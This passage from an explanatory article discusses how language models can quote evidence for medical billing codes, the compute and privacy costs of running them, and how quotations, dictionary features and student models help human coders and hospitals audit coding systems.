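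Quotations also expose gaps in the reference codes. In one note, a patient had sprained her wrist after hitting a pole while playing tennis. The model coded the sprain, the collision and the tennis, each with a quotation. The benchmark listed only the sprain and counted the other two as errors, although coding guidelines provide for both. When the team asked a 70-billion-parameter model to find evidence for 1.77 million codes assigned in MIMIC-IV, the model found none for 20.6% of them. The model probably missed the evidence for some of these, but the hospital must have based others on documents outside the discharge summary.

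Language models need more computing power than the other methods. Gemini had to process the note separately for each code, because it missed evidence when it received the whole list at once. The full version of Llama-3.3 needed four high-end graphics processors, though a compressed version did nearly as well on one. Hospitals cannot send patient records to an outside service without suitable agreements, which favors smaller models that they can run on their own machines. The 8-billion-parameter model trained in 22 hours on a single processor, not counting the work of building the passages.

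### What a coder gains

Quotations are the most useful of these explanations to a coder who has seven minutes per case. Software can discard any that are not in the note, and the rest direct the coder to short passages. They help even if they did not influence the prediction, because the coder is judging the patient's record, not the model. But a model asked only for supporting passages will return "concern for pneumonia" and omit the clear X-ray. Also asking for passages that count against the code would help coders catch wrong codes, though neither study tried this.

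Dictionary features can show a coder why a word like "and" is highlighted, but the coder still has to find the evidence. The features are more useful to developers, who can check the learned links for mistakes such as linking athlete's foot to ovarian cancer.

A student model is little help with a single note, and coders rejected most of the snippets from the one student they rated. But it needs only the teacher's inputs and outputs, so a hospital that buys a closed coding product could train students on its predictions and see which words go with each code. If a ward's stock phrase appeared near the top of a list, the hospital could ask the vendor about it, and could test whether the product relies on the phrase by deleting it from some notes and resubmitting them.
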